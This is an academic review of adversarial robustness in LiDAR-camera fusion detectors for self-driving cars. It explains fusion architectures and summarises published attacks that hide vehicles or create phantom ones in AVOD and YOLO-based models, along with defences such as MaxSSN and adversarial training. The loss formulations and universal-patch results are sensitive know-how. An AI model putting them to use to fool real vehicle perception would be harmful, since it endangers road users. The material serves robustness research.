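# Adversarial robustness of LiDAR-camera fusion models for 3D object detection in self-driving cars

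## How LiDAR-camera detectors work and what an adversarial object can change

A self-driving car has to detect the objects around it and estimate their distance and size. Many such cars do this with cameras and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A 3D object detector is a neural network that takes the sensor data and outputs a 3D box for each car, cyclist or pedestrian, along with a class and a confidence score. A fusion model is a 3D object detector that uses both LiDAR and camera data.

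Engineers built fusion models mainly for accuracy, but fusion also seemed to improve security, because an attacker would have to fool two very different sensors. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) cited the idea that several sensors give redundancy against sabotage. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes fusion as a generally recognised defence, and then attacks it. There is less evidence for this defence than its reputation suggests. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception and found that most of them target one sensor in isolation.

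Whether a second sensor protects a detector depends on where its data enter the network and on what an attacker can physically do to both sensors at once.

### What each sensor records

A camera records a dense grid of pixels, each with three colour values. The image captures detailed texture but does not record distance. All points along one line of sight project to the same pixel, so a small object nearby and a large one far away can produce the same image.

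A LiDAR sends out pulses in a fixed pattern of directions. For each pulse that comes back, it stores the distance, direction and strength of the reflection, and software converts these into x, y and z coordinates. The set of points from one sweep is called a point cloud. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues drove around Karlsruhe with a 64-beam scanner that turned ten times a second and returned about 120,000 points per turn (*Vision meets Robotics*). The points thin out quickly with distance. A rough calculation from the scanner's specifications, assuming evenly spaced beams, puts about 220 points on an upright surface one metre wide and half a metre tall when it is 10 metres away, and about 14 when it is 40 metres away.

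The weaknesses usually cited, as in *SARFusion* (2026), are that cameras suffer from depth ambiguity, while LiDAR points are sparse at long range and carry little information about what an object is. *PointPainting* (Vora, Lang and colleagues, 2019) shows a pedestrian and a pole 25 metres from the car that look nearly the same in the point cloud but are easy to tell apart in the photograph.

To combine the two records, software has to know which pixel shows which laser point, and calibration supplies that link. Engineers measure how the LiDAR sits relative to the camera and how the lens maps directions to pixels. Geiger and colleagues write the projection of a LiDAR point x to an image point y as

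y = P · R · T · x

T first moves the point from the LiDAR's coordinates into the camera's, R then applies a small rotation that aligns the car's several cameras, and P finally applies the focal length and the image centre. A point X metres to the right of the camera and Z metres in front of it lands in pixel column f·X/Z + c, where f is the focal length in pixels and c is the column of the image centre. Because of the division by Z, the pixel position alone doesn't give the point's distance.

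The two sensors also record at slightly different moments, and a moving car changes position in between. For data from six cameras and a spinning LiDAR, Vora and colleagues therefore correct each point for the car's movement between the laser measurement and the camera exposure. *TransFusion* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2022) points out that a small calibration error can project a point outside the object it came from, so that the network matches it with the wrong part of the image.

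### From features to scored boxes

A detector's neural network first turns pixels and points into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise each part of the input. Its last layers turn these features into boxes. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2022) represents a box by the three coordinates of its centre and by its length, width, height, heading angle and class.

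*Joint 3D Proposal Generation and Object Detection from View Aggregation* (Ku, Mozifian and colleagues, 2017) describes AVOD, a detector that works in two stages. AVOD lays template boxes, known as anchors, over the ground at half-metre intervals and discards those that contain no LiDAR points, which leaves between 80,000 and 100,000. For each remaining anchor, a small network outputs a score for "object or background" and six corrections to the anchor's position and size. The second stage takes the best few hundred candidates, called proposals, and predicts a class, a heading and a tighter box for each. Ku and colleagues note that no later stage can recover an object that the first stage missed. An attacker could therefore hide an object by making the first stage miss it.

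Researchers measure how much two boxes overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the volume or area the boxes share divided by the volume or area they cover together. If a car has a footprint of 4 by 2 metres and the predicted box is the right size but sits 40 centimetres too far to one side, the shared area is 6.4 square metres, the combined area is 9.6, and the IoU is 0.67.

Detectors use IoU to label anchors in training and to remove duplicate boxes at run time. In training, AVOD treats a car anchor as an object if its IoU with a real car exceeds 0.5 and as background if it stays below 0.3. At run time, dozens of anchors around one car will all score well, so non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, and repeats with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. Finally, the system drops all boxes below a confidence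 threshold.

An attacker can interfere at several of these steps. Hiding an object requires lowering the scores of all its overlapping candidates below the threshold. Raising scores over empty road creates a phantom object, and shifting a box leaves the object detected but in the wrong place. Whether an attack hides an object also depends on the system's threshold. Lowering a car's score from 0.8 to 0.35 hides it if the threshold is 0.4, but not if it is 0.3.

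### Datasets and scores

Nearly all the experiments use one of three public datasets. KITTI, recorded in Karlsruhe, pairs 64-beam LiDAR with front-facing cameras and has 7,481 labelled training frames. nuScenes has 1,000 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras around the car and a sparser 32-beam LiDAR. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019) introduced Waymo Open, which has 1,150 20-second scenes with synchronised, calibrated LiDAR and cameras.

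The standard accuracy score, mean average precision (mAP), combines precision (the share of predicted boxes that are right) and recall (the share of real objects found). Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies, and mAP is its mean over object classes.

Benchmarks differ in how they decide whether a detection is correct. KITTI requires a minimum IoU, and *MVX-Net* (Sindagi, Zhou and Tuzel, 2019) reports its KITTI results at 0.7. Caesar and colleagues dropped IoU for nuScenes because a small error in position gives a pedestrian's narrow box an IoU of zero. They match boxes by the distance between centres on the ground, and average over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The car box in the example above, 40 centimetres off, would fail at an IoU of 0.7 but pass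 all four nuScenes limits. An attack that mostly shifts boxes sideways can therefore cause a large drop in a detector's KITTI score but little change in its nuScenes score. Even without an attack, when Sindagi and colleagues raised the required IoU from 0.7 to 0.8, their fusion model's score on objects of medium difficulty fell from 73.3 to 33.2.

mAP is also poorly suited to measuring attacks because it averages over every object in every scene, so hiding one car directly ahead barely changes it. Mao and colleagues criticize average precision for penalizing a missed nearby object about as much as a missed distant one, although the nearby one is far more dangerous. Many attack papers therefore report an attack success rate (ASR) instead, which is the share of attempts that cause the intended error. Each paper defines that error for itself.

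### Where the two sensors meet

Papers define "early fusion" and "late fusion" differently. Sindagi and colleagues call AVOD late fusion, but it would count as early fusion for Cheng and colleagues, who use that term for everything short of merging finished boxes. It is safer to classify detectors by what passes from one sensor's branch to the other's, and when, which gives three levels.

In data-level fusion, the system attaches one sensor's data or features to the other's input before detection begins. PointPainting, the model of Vora and colleagues, is a clean example:

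1. An image network assigns every pixel a score for each class, such as car, pedestrian, cyclist or background.
2. Calibration projects each LiDAR point into the image.
3. The system appends the class scores at that pixel to the point, so a KITTI point with four numbers (x, y, z and reflectance) becomes one with eight.
4. An ordinary LiDAR detector, trained on these "painted" points, outputs the boxes.

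On nuScenes, painting raised one LiDAR detector's mAP by 6.3 points. The gain was 1.9 points for cars, 10.1 for bicycles and 16.8 for traffic cones. A plausible explanation is that the painted detector relies on the image most for classes whose shape is least informative, so an attack on the image would probably harm those classes most.

Another data-level design uses the camera image to narrow the search. A 2D detector draws boxes on the image, and the 3D detector looks only at LiDAR points inside the cone of space behind each box. This caps recall, because an object that the 2D detector misses never reaches the LiDAR stage.

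Feature-level fusion combines learned features from both sensors inside the network. Most recent models work this way, in one of four main forms.

Fusing features at individual LiDAR points is the approach closest to painting. MVX-Net projects each LiDAR point into the image, takes a 512-number feature from an image network, compresses it to 16 numbers, and appends them to the point. The MVX-Net paper calls this early fusion, and it does border on data-level fusion. Unlike PointPainting, which appends finished class scores, MVX-Net appends learned features, and the layers that follow learn how to combine them with the geometry. On medium-difficulty KITTI objects, its average precision for 3D boxes was 73.3%, against 65.7% for the LiDAR-only version. When boxes were compared from above, ignoring height, the gap was only about one percentage point.

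AVOD fuses camera and LiDAR features separately for each candidate box. It projects the box into the image and into a top-down LiDAR map, crops the features from each, resizes the two crops to the same shape and averages them element by element. It does this first for the anchors and again for the surviving proposals. The average weights the two sensors equally, but training can still make one sensor's features larger than the other's.

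In bird's-eye-view fusion, both sensors' features go onto a shared top-down grid. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFusion*, adopted it because attaching image features to LiDAR points wastes most of the image: with a 32-beam LiDAR, fewer than 5% of camera features find a matching point. A photograph has no depth, so their network predicts one, as a set of probabilities over 118 half-metre steps along each pixel's line of sight. It then copies the pixel's feature to all 118 positions, weighted by those probabilities. Six cameras produce about two million such copies per frame. The network adds them up within each grid cell, joins the result to the LiDAR features for the same cell, and passes the grid through further layers that smooth out misalignments. (A second model with the name BEVFusion, from a group at Peking University, appeared the same year. Attack papers often test both.)

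By design, image features here reach cells that hold no LiDAR points. As a result, something painted on a surface can affect the grid well away from its actual position if the model estimates its depth wrongly.

The fourth form is cross-attention, in which a network learns which parts of one input are relevant to an item in another. TransFusion, by Bai and colleagues, first uses LiDAR features to pick likely object centres and draw initial boxes. For each candidate, it then uses the image features around the centre's projected position, giving less weight to those farther away. Bai and colleagues call this a soft association, in contrast to the hard link between one point and one pixel in PointPainting and MVX-Net, and they report that it holds up better against poor images and calibration errors. These faults are accidental rather than chosen to do the most damage, so the result doesn't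 settle how the design performs against an attacker.

Decision-level fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and then merges the boxes. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) lists weighted averaging, picking the more confident box and hand-written rules as merging methods. A typical rule projects the LiDAR box into the image and accepts the pair if its IoU with the camera box exceeds a set threshold. *Navigating Threats* (2024) classifies the driving platforms Apollo and Autoware as decision-level fusion.

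*CLOCs* (Pang, Morris and Radha, 2020) replaced the hand-written rule with a small network. It takes candidates from both detectors before duplicate removal, with very low thresholds, and pairs every 2D box with every 3D box that it overlaps. The network receives the IoU, the two confidence scores and the distance from the car for each pair, and computes a new score for each 3D box. A 3D box that overlaps no 2D box remains a candidate, with a marker showing that it has no match. The paper notes that late fusion "prunes rather than creates new detections". A confident camera box can raise the score of a weak LiDAR candidate, but the camera cannot add an object that the LiDAR detector did not propose.

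| Model | Level | What the image contributes | Where candidate boxes come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPainting | data | class scores attached to points | LiDAR points |
| MVX-Net | feature (points) | learned features attached to points | LiDAR points |
| AVOD | feature (proposals) | features averaged with LiDAR features | anchors that contain LiDAR points |
| BEVFusion | feature (bird's-eye view) | features spread along lines of sight | the joint grid |
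| TransFusion | feature (cross-attention) | features around each candidate | LiDAR features, with optional help from the image |
| CLOCs | decision | 2D boxes and their scores | the LiDAR detector |

In four of the six models, a candidate has to start from LiDAR data. Phantom objects would therefore likely be hard to create through the camera alone, and an object that vanishes from the point cloud would likely be missed whatever the image shows. An attack through the camera may still hide an object, because the image affects the candidate's score.

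How much it affects the score is partly a matter of arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues work through a toy network with two image features, a₁ and a₂, and three LiDAR features. The next layer computes three fused features, each a weighted sum of all five. Now an attacker changes the image so that a₁ shifts by Δ, and leaves the LiDAR alone. Each fused feature cᵢ becomes

c′ᵢ = cᵢ + wᵢ₁ · Δ

where wᵢ₁ is the weight that the layer gives to a₁. All three fused features have moved, although most of the input is clean, and every later layer works with the altered values. The size of the damage depends on the weights. If the network had passed on only a₂, the attack would have done nothing. In decision-level fusion the same attack stops at the camera's own boxes and scores, and the LiDAR detector's output stays exactly as it was. What happens then is up to the merging rule.

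### Adversarial objects and their physical limits

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose, usually by numerical optimisation, so that a model gets it wrong, while the alteration stays within some stated limit. Without the limit the idea is empty, since anyone can defeat a camera by covering the lens. For an object in the street, the attacker's problem looks like this:

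choose o from the allowed set S to minimise the average, over placements t, of L( f( image of o at t, points from o at t ) )

Here o is the object's shape, surface or both, f is the detector, and t covers the scene, the distance and the angle. The loss L is small when the attack works. To make the detector miss objects, Cheng and colleagues use the squared detection scores as the loss, and optimisation pushes them towards zero. An attacker who knows the model's parameters (the white-box case) can calculate which small change to o lowers the loss fastest. In the black-box case, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs and has to search by trial and error, or build the attack on another model, in which case it may not work on the target.

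The physical limits are in the set S and in the way that o turns into sensor data.

An attack on data files can change each pixel and each point separately, but a real object has one shape, which determines both its outline in the camera image and the LiDAR points it returns. Paint changes the image but barely changes the positions of the points. The attacker therefore has to find one object that works for both the image and the point cloud, but doesn't have to coordinate two devices, because the object reaches both sensors at the same moment and in the same place.

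Laser rays are discrete. A LiDAR measures a surface only where a pulse happens to hit it. A carefully designed ridge that is narrower than the gap between pulses may return no point at all, and once the car has moved a little the pulses land elsewhere on the object. A solid object also blocks the pulses that hit it, which removes points from whatever stands behind. (The same geometry of rays restricts attackers who inject false points with a laser.)

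An adversarial object's size must be limited because it has to fit on a roof, a vehicle or a stretch of road, and because an attack with a very large object gives little evidence of a weakness in the detector. A sheet that covers a whole car hides it without any optimisation, and a self-driving car should stop for a boulder in its lane anyway.

The effect also has to persist as distance and angle change. In one second, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres, and a LiDAR turning ten times a second records ten sweeps. As the car approaches, the object grows in the image and returns more LiDAR points. An object that fools the detector in one frame and fails in the next nine is unlikely to affect how the car drives. The problem above therefore averages over placements. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, project the pattern into the scene as it would look lying on the road or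 fixed to a vehicle, rather than pasting it flat onto the photograph. Simulating the LiDAR side is harder, since the attacker also has to compute which pulses would hit the new surface and where.

### What a second sensor can and cannot buy

To see the case for redundancy, suppose each sensor has its own detector, each detector misses a real object 10% of the time and reports one that isn't there 10% of the time, and the errors are independent.

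If the car accepts a box when either sensor reports it, it misses an object only when both sensors do, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But it also accepts phantoms from either sensor, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. If the car requires both sensors to agree, it has 19% misses and 1% phantoms. Compared with a single sensor, either rule cuts one kind of error tenfold and nearly doubles the other. The last two columns show what happens when an attacker fully controls what one detector reports and doesn't affect the other.

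| Rule (illustrative figures) | Misses, no attack | Phantoms, no attack | Misses when an attacker hides the object from one sensor | Phantoms when an attacker plants one in one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if either sensor reports it | 1% | 19% | 10% | 100% |
| Accept only if both report it | 19% | 1% | 100% | 10% |

Each rule withstands only one of the two kinds of attack. Even then, the car loses the tenfold benefit of the second sensor, and its error rate returns to that of the sensor the attacker left alone.

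An object that acts on both sensors does worse damage, because the multiplication depended on independence. Say an adversarial object makes each detector fail in 60% of encounters. If the failures were independent, both would fail together 36% of the time. If the same viewing angles and distances trigger both, the joint figure is 60%, and the second sensor has added nothing. (Independence is doubtful without an attacker too. An object that is far away or half hidden is hard for both sensors.)

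A more sophisticated rule cannot avoid the failures shown in the table if it uses only the two sensors' reports. Suppose the LiDAR reports an object and the camera does not. Either the object is real and an attacker has hidden it from the camera, or it is a phantom that an attacker has planted in the LiDAR data. The reports are identical in both situations, so a fixed rule must give the same answer, which will be wrong in one of them. The same holds with the sensors swapped. A rule that always follows the LiDAR resists both hiding and phantoms when the attacker can reach only the camera, but fails against both when the attacker can reach the LiDAR. Cheng and colleagues reach the same conclusion from practice, noting that a monitor may detect that the two sensors disagree but that which one to trust remains uncertain. Khan and colleagues conclude more generally that the logic for reconciling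 sensors is itself a new point of failure.

A fusion network uses scores, shapes and surroundings, not just two yes-or-no reports, so it may learn to give a confident LiDAR box with the dimensions of a car more weight than a low-confidence camera detection. This is an advantage over the yes-or-no scheme in the table. But the attacker optimises those same scores and features, so experiments are needed to show how much of the advantage remains.

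### More robust than what?

Papers often report that fusion is "more robust" or "less robust" without stating whether the comparison is with a LiDAR-only or a camera-only detector, and the same data can support opposite conclusions depending on which is used. Cheng and colleagues list the mAP on clean data of the BEVFusion model from Liu and colleagues as 0.333 with cameras alone, 0.576 with LiDAR alone and 0.664 with both. If an attack on the images cut the fusion model's mAP to 0.500, it would fall below that of the LiDAR-only version, which has no camera to attack, but remain well above the camera-only version's mAP on clean data.

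The comparison with LiDAR-only models is more demanding, and it is hard to dismiss for current fusion models. For DeepInteraction, another fusion model on the same list, the camera raises clean mAP only from 0.692 to 0.699. Leaving out the camera would be reasonable for an owner who cared only about nuScenes accuracy and resistance to printed patches. But real cars need cameras for other tasks, such as reading traffic signs, and a LiDAR-only car is fully exposed to attacks on the LiDAR.

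A comparison of a LiDAR-only detector with a fusion model can use the same attack on both, or the strongest attack found against each. Using the same attack takes less computation and shows what happens if somebody has already built that particular object. But an object optimised against the LiDAR-only detector exploits that detector's weaknesses, so the fusion model may resist it only because the two networks differ. A fair test of the architecture optimises a new attack against each model, with the same limits on size and placement. Even then, a stronger attack may exist that nobody has found, so a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one.

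Attack success rates also need careful reading, because detectors miss many objects even without an attack. If a paper counts only the objects that a model detected on clean data, a fusion model can be at a disadvantage. It may detect more of the difficult objects than a LiDAR-only detector does, but with scores barely above the threshold, so an attack can easily make it miss them. The attack success rate can then be higher for the fusion model even when it still detects more objects in total.

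## Changing one sensor's data in simulation: early fusion, late fusion and the AVOD detector

A fusion model can be perfectly accurate on clean data and still fail when one sensor's data are wrong, even if the other sensor recorded most of what the model needed. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, explained this with a model small enough to solve by hand. Suppose that y, the quantity to predict, depends on three pieces of information. Only the camera records z₁ (colour, say), only the LiDAR records z₂ (depth), and both record z₃ (whether there is an object at all):

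y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃

The model has to get z₁ from the camera and z₂ from the LiDAR, but it can get z₃ from either, or partly from each. If it gives the camera's copy of z₃ a weight g₁ and the LiDAR's copy a weight g₂, its predictions on clean data are exact whenever g₁ + g₂ = β₃, so training on clean data does not favor any particular split. But the split affects how much error a faulty sensor causes. Random noise of variance σ² in the camera data causes an expected squared error of σ²(β₁² + g₁²), and the same noise in the LiDAR data causes σ²(β₂² + g₂²).

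As an illustration, take β₁ = 1, β₂ = 2, β₃ = 3 and σ² = 1.

| Where the model gets the shared information | Error, noisy camera | Error, noisy LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| All from the LiDAR (g₁ = 0, g₂ = 3) | 1 | 13 |
| Half from each (g₁ = g₂ = 1.5) | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| Mostly from the camera (g₁ = 2, g₂ = 1) | 5 | 5 |

Training on noisy data looks like an obvious remedy, but adding noise to both sensors at once doesn't solve the problem. It minimises the sum of the two errors, which is 9.5 for the equal split and 10 for the bottom row, so it settles on the equal split and leaves the LiDAR as the weak point. Kim and Ghosh proposed a loss that counts only the worse of the two cases, and named it MaxSSN, for maximum single-source noise:

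L_MaxSSN = max{ L(y, f(x₁ + ε₁, x₂)), L(y, f(x₁, x₂ + ε₂)) }

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two sensors' data, ε₁ and ε₂ are the noise, and L is the ordinary prediction loss. Minimising it in the example gives the bottom row. (If one sensor's private information outweighs everything else, the best solution takes all the shared information from the other sensor.)

Kim and Ghosh's algorithm trains the whole network because nobody knows which weights in a deep network carry the shared information. It alternates between clean and noisy batches. For a noisy batch, it corrupts one sensor's data at a time, computes the loss for each case, and updates the network to reduce the larger loss.

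They also designed a new fusion layer, the latent ensemble layer (LEL). A network's features form a stack of channels, each of which is a grid of values for one learned quantity. AVOD, the two-stage detector by Ku and colleagues, averages the fifth camera channel with the fifth LiDAR channel and so on, whether or not the two have anything to do with each other. LEL learns which channels to mix:

output channel j = φ( Σₖ wⱼₖ · zₖ )

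The sum runs over all channels zₖ of both sensors, φ is a simple nonlinear function, and a penalty pushes most of the weights wⱼₖ to zero. Some channels can therefore pass through the layer without mixing with the other sensor's channels.

Kim and Ghosh tested both ideas on AVOD, using cars from the KITTI dataset. They added heavy random noise either to the pixels or to the LiDAR coordinates (with a standard deviation of 15 centimetres), and recorded the lower of the two scores. The table gives average precision for 3D boxes on objects of moderate difficulty.

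| Fusion layer | Training | Clean data | Worse of the two noisy cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | ordinary | 72.7 | 41.8 |
| Averaging | noise in both sensors at once | 66.7 | 52.7 |
| Averaging | MaxSSN | 67.1 | 62.1 |
| LEL | ordinary | 67.7 | 54.0 |
| LEL | MaxSSN | 65.0 | 60.4 |

MaxSSN training recovered about 20 of the 31 points that the ordinary model had lost to noise, and shrank the gap between the two sensors' scores from 22.4 points to 3.4. LEL helped even without special training. Accuracy on clean data held steady for easy cars (76.4 before MaxSSN training, 76.3 after) but fell by between 5 and 8 points for moderate ones, though Kim and Ghosh describe it as preserved.

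Random noise is much weaker than an attack, though, because it pushes the features in no particular direction, whereas an attacker looks for the most damaging one.

### Early and late fusion under attack

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) replaced the noise with optimised changes. They built two fusion detectors from the same image detector, YOLOv4, so that the designs differ mainly in where they combine the sensors' data. Both output 2D boxes in the image, not 3D boxes, which let the researchers compare them directly with a camera-only detector.

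For the LiDAR input, they projected each point cloud into the image to make a depth map, in which every pixel stores a distance, and filled each empty pixel with the value from the nearest projected point. A second map stores how far each pixel is from that point. YOLO-Early stacks the two maps with the three colour channels and runs one network on all five, which is data-level fusion. YOLO-Late processes the photograph and the maps in separate networks and joins their features just before the layers that output boxes. This is feature-level fusion despite the model's name, so the comparison does not test systems that merge finished boxes.

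The attacker solves

maximise L( f(x₁ + m·δ, x₂), y ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where δ is the change to the attacked sensor's data, ε is its permitted size, and the mask m limits it to part of the input. The optimiser repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the detector's loss most and trims whatever exceeds the limit. An attack on the image changes colour values, and an attack on the LiDAR shifts points in space without adding or removing any. Wang and colleagues ran each kind both on the whole input and only inside the cars' boxes.

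On 202 clean frames from Waymo Open, YOLO-Early had an mAP of 0.361 and YOLO-Late 0.350, compared with 0.322 for the camera-only detector and 0.238 for the LiDAR-only detector. In all four attack settings, fusion was more robust than the detector that used only the attacked sensor. The gain in robustness was greatest for LiDAR attacks and for attacks on the whole image.

This supports redundancy, but only against a weak baseline. The LiDAR-only detector's mAP stays at 0.238 under any image attack, while a strong enough attack on the whole image made every model that depends on the image perform very badly.

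YOLO-Early was clearly more robust than YOLO-Late against changes to the whole image. There was almost no difference between them in the other three settings, including the two that confined the attack to cars.

Even this modest advantage for early fusion may not be general, because an earlier paper from the same group found the opposite. In *Towards Robust Sensor Fusion in Visual Perception*, Wang, Wu and Vorobeychik (2020) mainly studied a simpler task, deciding whether there is a car in the lane within 20 metres, with 306 KITTI scenes for training. A patch they optimised inside the car's box fooled early fusion as easily as it fooled an image-only classifier, or more easily, depending on the image network, while late fusion was less vulnerable. The two papers used different tasks, datasets and LiDAR networks, so it's hard to say which difference reversed the ranking.

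Outside driving, *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) also found early fusion less robust, both in recognising actions from video frames and in a task that combines video, audio and text. The suggested reason is that early mixing lets the attacked input influence how the network extracts features from the clean ones, much as in the toy network of Cheng and colleagues. This is a good reason to expect late fusion to be more robust, but evidently late fusion isn't more robust in every case.

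### When training against attacks backfires

The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked inputs. The simplest version for a fusion model attacks only one sensor's data, but Wang and colleagues found that this often made the model less robust.

Training YOLO-Early on attacks against the whole image cut its mAP on clean Waymo data from 0.361 to 0.200. It also made the model less robust to those attacks, except at strengths where every model fails. YOLO-Late gained some robustness to them, but one version learned to draw a huge box around a car. Such a box is safe in that it contains the car, but it doesn't help decide whether there is room to pass. On KITTI the loss of clean accuracy was smaller, from 0.478 to 0.411 for YOLO-Early.

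Models trained against image attacks became much more vulnerable to LiDAR attacks. Training against LiDAR attacks also made models more vulnerable to image attacks, but the effect was smaller. The one exception was YOLO-Late, which became no more vulnerable to image attacks when its training attacks shifted only the LiDAR points on cars.

Kim and Ghosh's small model may explain why. If training adds noise only to the camera, the model does best by taking all the shared information from the LiDAR, as in the top row of the first table. The error from a noisy camera then falls to 1, but the error from a noisy LiDAR rises to 13. A deep network may similarly shift its reliance to whichever sensor isn't attacked in training. This doesn't explain why YOLO-Early became less robust on the sensor that was attacked in its training. Wang and colleagues attribute that to unrealistically strong attacks,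 which make the model overly cautious.

The other results fit this account. Training with attacks confined to cars did less harm to clean accuracy and to robustness against attacks on the other sensor. Training against attacks on both sensors at once removed some of the side effects. This joint training usually gave better results with attacks confined to cars than with attacks on the whole input, even when the test attack changed the whole input. The gains were small, however, and the model with no adversarial training was the most robust when attacks moved only the LiDAR points on cars, the most realistic of the LiDAR settings.

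### Breaking AVOD through the image

In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) attacked AVOD, which outputs 3D boxes rather than the image boxes that the YOLO models produce. AVOD was among the most accurate open-source models on KITTI at the time. The white-box attacks changed only the image, not the LiDAR points. Park and colleagues excluded designs in which a 2D image detector picks the regions to search, because any known attack on the image detector would defeat the whole system.

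To hide an object they minimised

L(w + δ, B) = Σ C(w + δ, b) + ε · D(w + δ, w)

where w is the image, δ the change, C the confidence of a candidate box b, and B the set of candidate boxes around the object. D measures how far the altered image departs from the original, and ε now sets how heavily that counts. The difficulty is that non-maximum suppression hides all of B except the best box. Park and colleagues therefore attacked the box that was visible. Once its score fell far enough, either the object was gone or the next-best box appeared, and they attacked that one.

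Park and colleagues ran the attack on 3,000 KITTI scenes. It hid 94.17% of the 10,920 vehicles that AVOD had detected, and 97.11% of the pedestrians and cyclists. A reversed version of the loss created phantom vehicles with 89.1% success, even though they removed every anchor that contained no LiDAR points. So a phantom needs some LiDAR points in the right place, but those points don't have to look like a car.

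These attacks compute a new change for every image. Park and colleagues also optimised a single universal patch to hide any vehicle, resizing it to fit each one. It hid 64.03% of vehicles, while patches of random noise in the same positions hid none, so the patch did not succeed simply by covering too much of the car. They optimised it on the KITTI validation images and mention no separate set of vehicles for the test, so 64% may overstate how well it would work on new vehicles.

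### Reliance on LiDAR and failure through the camera

AVOD's design treats the two sensors symmetrically, so Park and colleagues tested whether the trained model did too. They paired each of 600 images with each of 600 LiDAR sweeps, producing 360,000 combinations, nearly all mismatched. AVOD still found 91% of the objects in the LiDAR data, and only 19% of the boxes it reported matched no real object. It evidently relied far more on the LiDAR than on the image.

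AVOD's design explains part of this result. It considers only anchors that contain LiDAR points, so it can't place a box where the LiDAR recorded nothing, even if the image shows an object there. KITTI scenes also resemble each other, with cars ahead and along the kerb, so a wrong photograph will sometimes show a car in roughly the right spot, though such coincidences seem unlikely to explain a figure as high as 91%.

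A model that largely ignores a wrong photograph can still fail because of a slightly altered one. The swap test measures how much the model's output changes over ordinary images, while an attack searches for the image that changes it most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AVOD reports a car when the sum of a LiDAR term and an image term is above zero. A clearly visible car gets +4 from the LiDAR. In ordinary photographs, including photographs of the wrong street, the image term stays between −1 and +1, so the sum never falls below 3 and AVOD always finds the car. But nothing in the network keeps the image term above −1. No training image took it to −5, so training never corrected for one that did. An attacker who can calculate how each pixel affects the term can build such an image, which lowers the sum to −1, and AVOD then misses the car.

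So a low average influence gives no protection unless something also limits the maximum. The image term here rarely helps the model, and an attacker can always use it against the model. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* likewise attributes successful attacks on fusion mainly to image features that are easy to corrupt.

Creating a phantom object took larger changes than hiding a real one, with a median change per pixel of more than 1.3 compared with about 0.28. Park and colleagues attribute this to AVOD's heavier reliance on LiDAR. The two-stage design probably matters as well, because a phantom has to pass both stages, while an attacker can hide an object by making either stage miss it.

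Park and colleagues noticed that AVOD's reliance on LiDAR contradicts the 2020 paper by Wang and colleagues, in which the models relied mainly on the image and attacks on the LiDAR points inside a car's box never succeeded. They attribute the difference to the 2020 models, which join existing networks and were not designed for fusion from the start, and point to those models' lower accuracy (an average precision of 60.3, against 71.88 for AVOD).

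In an appendix to the 2022 paper, Wang and colleagues also attacked AVOD. They found both of its inputs very vulnerable and the LiDAR input even more so. So the same group found that the image dominated in its own models but the LiDAR mattered a great deal in AVOD, which supports Park and colleagues' view that the difference is in the models. But Wang and colleagues give a more specific explanation than "true" fusion. AVOD receives its LiDAR data as a top-down map, which preserves the shift of every point. The YOLO models receive a depth map, and projecting the points and filling the gaps smooths away part of the attack.

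The task is another possible explanation. A 2D box in the image needs no distance, and Kim and Ghosh remark that colour images typically dominate in 2D detection. A 3D box must also be at the right distance. These experiments don't separate the explanations, of which there are at least three. Running AVOD on depth maps would be a first step towards doing so.

(Comparing the two inputs of one model is shaky in any case, since there's no exchange rate between a change in colour and a shift in centimetres. The firmer result is that LiDAR attacks hurt AVOD far more than they hurt the YOLO models.)

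### What the defences did for AVOD

Park and colleagues tried four defences, including both of Kim and Ghosh's ideas, and measured how often each attack still succeeded on vehicles.

| Version of AVOD | Vehicles hidden | Phantoms created |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 89% |
| Trained on distorted images (such as fog and snow) | 92% | 85% |
| MaxSSN loss | 87% | 81% |
| MaxSSN loss and LEL | 80% | 39% |
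| Adversarial training | 63% | 51% |

MaxSSN recovered most of the accuracy that AVOD lost to random noise, but it lowered the success rate of the hiding attack by only 7 percentage points. A model can learn to average out random noise without becoming less sensitive to changes in the direction an attacker chooses. Of Kim and Ghosh's methods, only LEL had a large effect against the attacks. It more than halved the rate of phantoms but did little to stop vehicles from being hidden.

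Adversarial training was the best defence against the hiding attack, although the attack still succeeded almost two times in three. It also lowered AVOD's accuracy on clean data, as did both versions with MaxSSN. The success rates don't measure how much the attacker had to change the image. Park and colleagues' loss penalises large changes but sets no fixed limit, so a defence could have forced the attacker to make much more visible changes without lowering the success rate.

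### Which of these attacks could happen on a road

Most of these attacks could not be carried out in the physical world. Changing every pixel of a photograph, including the sky, requires access to the image file. The attacks behind Park and colleagues' 94% and 89% figures do this, as do Wang and colleagues' whole-image attacks. Shifting every LiDAR point by its own small amount is also infeasible, because no surface would return such a pattern.

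As Wang and colleagues say, confining their attacks to the boxes around cars brings them closer to being physically realizable. But the attacker still sets each pixel and point separately, for a single frame. The boxes also contain bits of road and background that a sticker on the car would not cover.

Park and colleagues' universal patch comes closest to a physical attack. It is a single pattern that stays on the vehicle, and because it is flat, leaving the LiDAR data unchanged is reasonable. But the patch was only digital, and the test didn't vary the lighting or follow a vehicle as it came closer. The 64% result suggests that a printed patch might work, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often one would.

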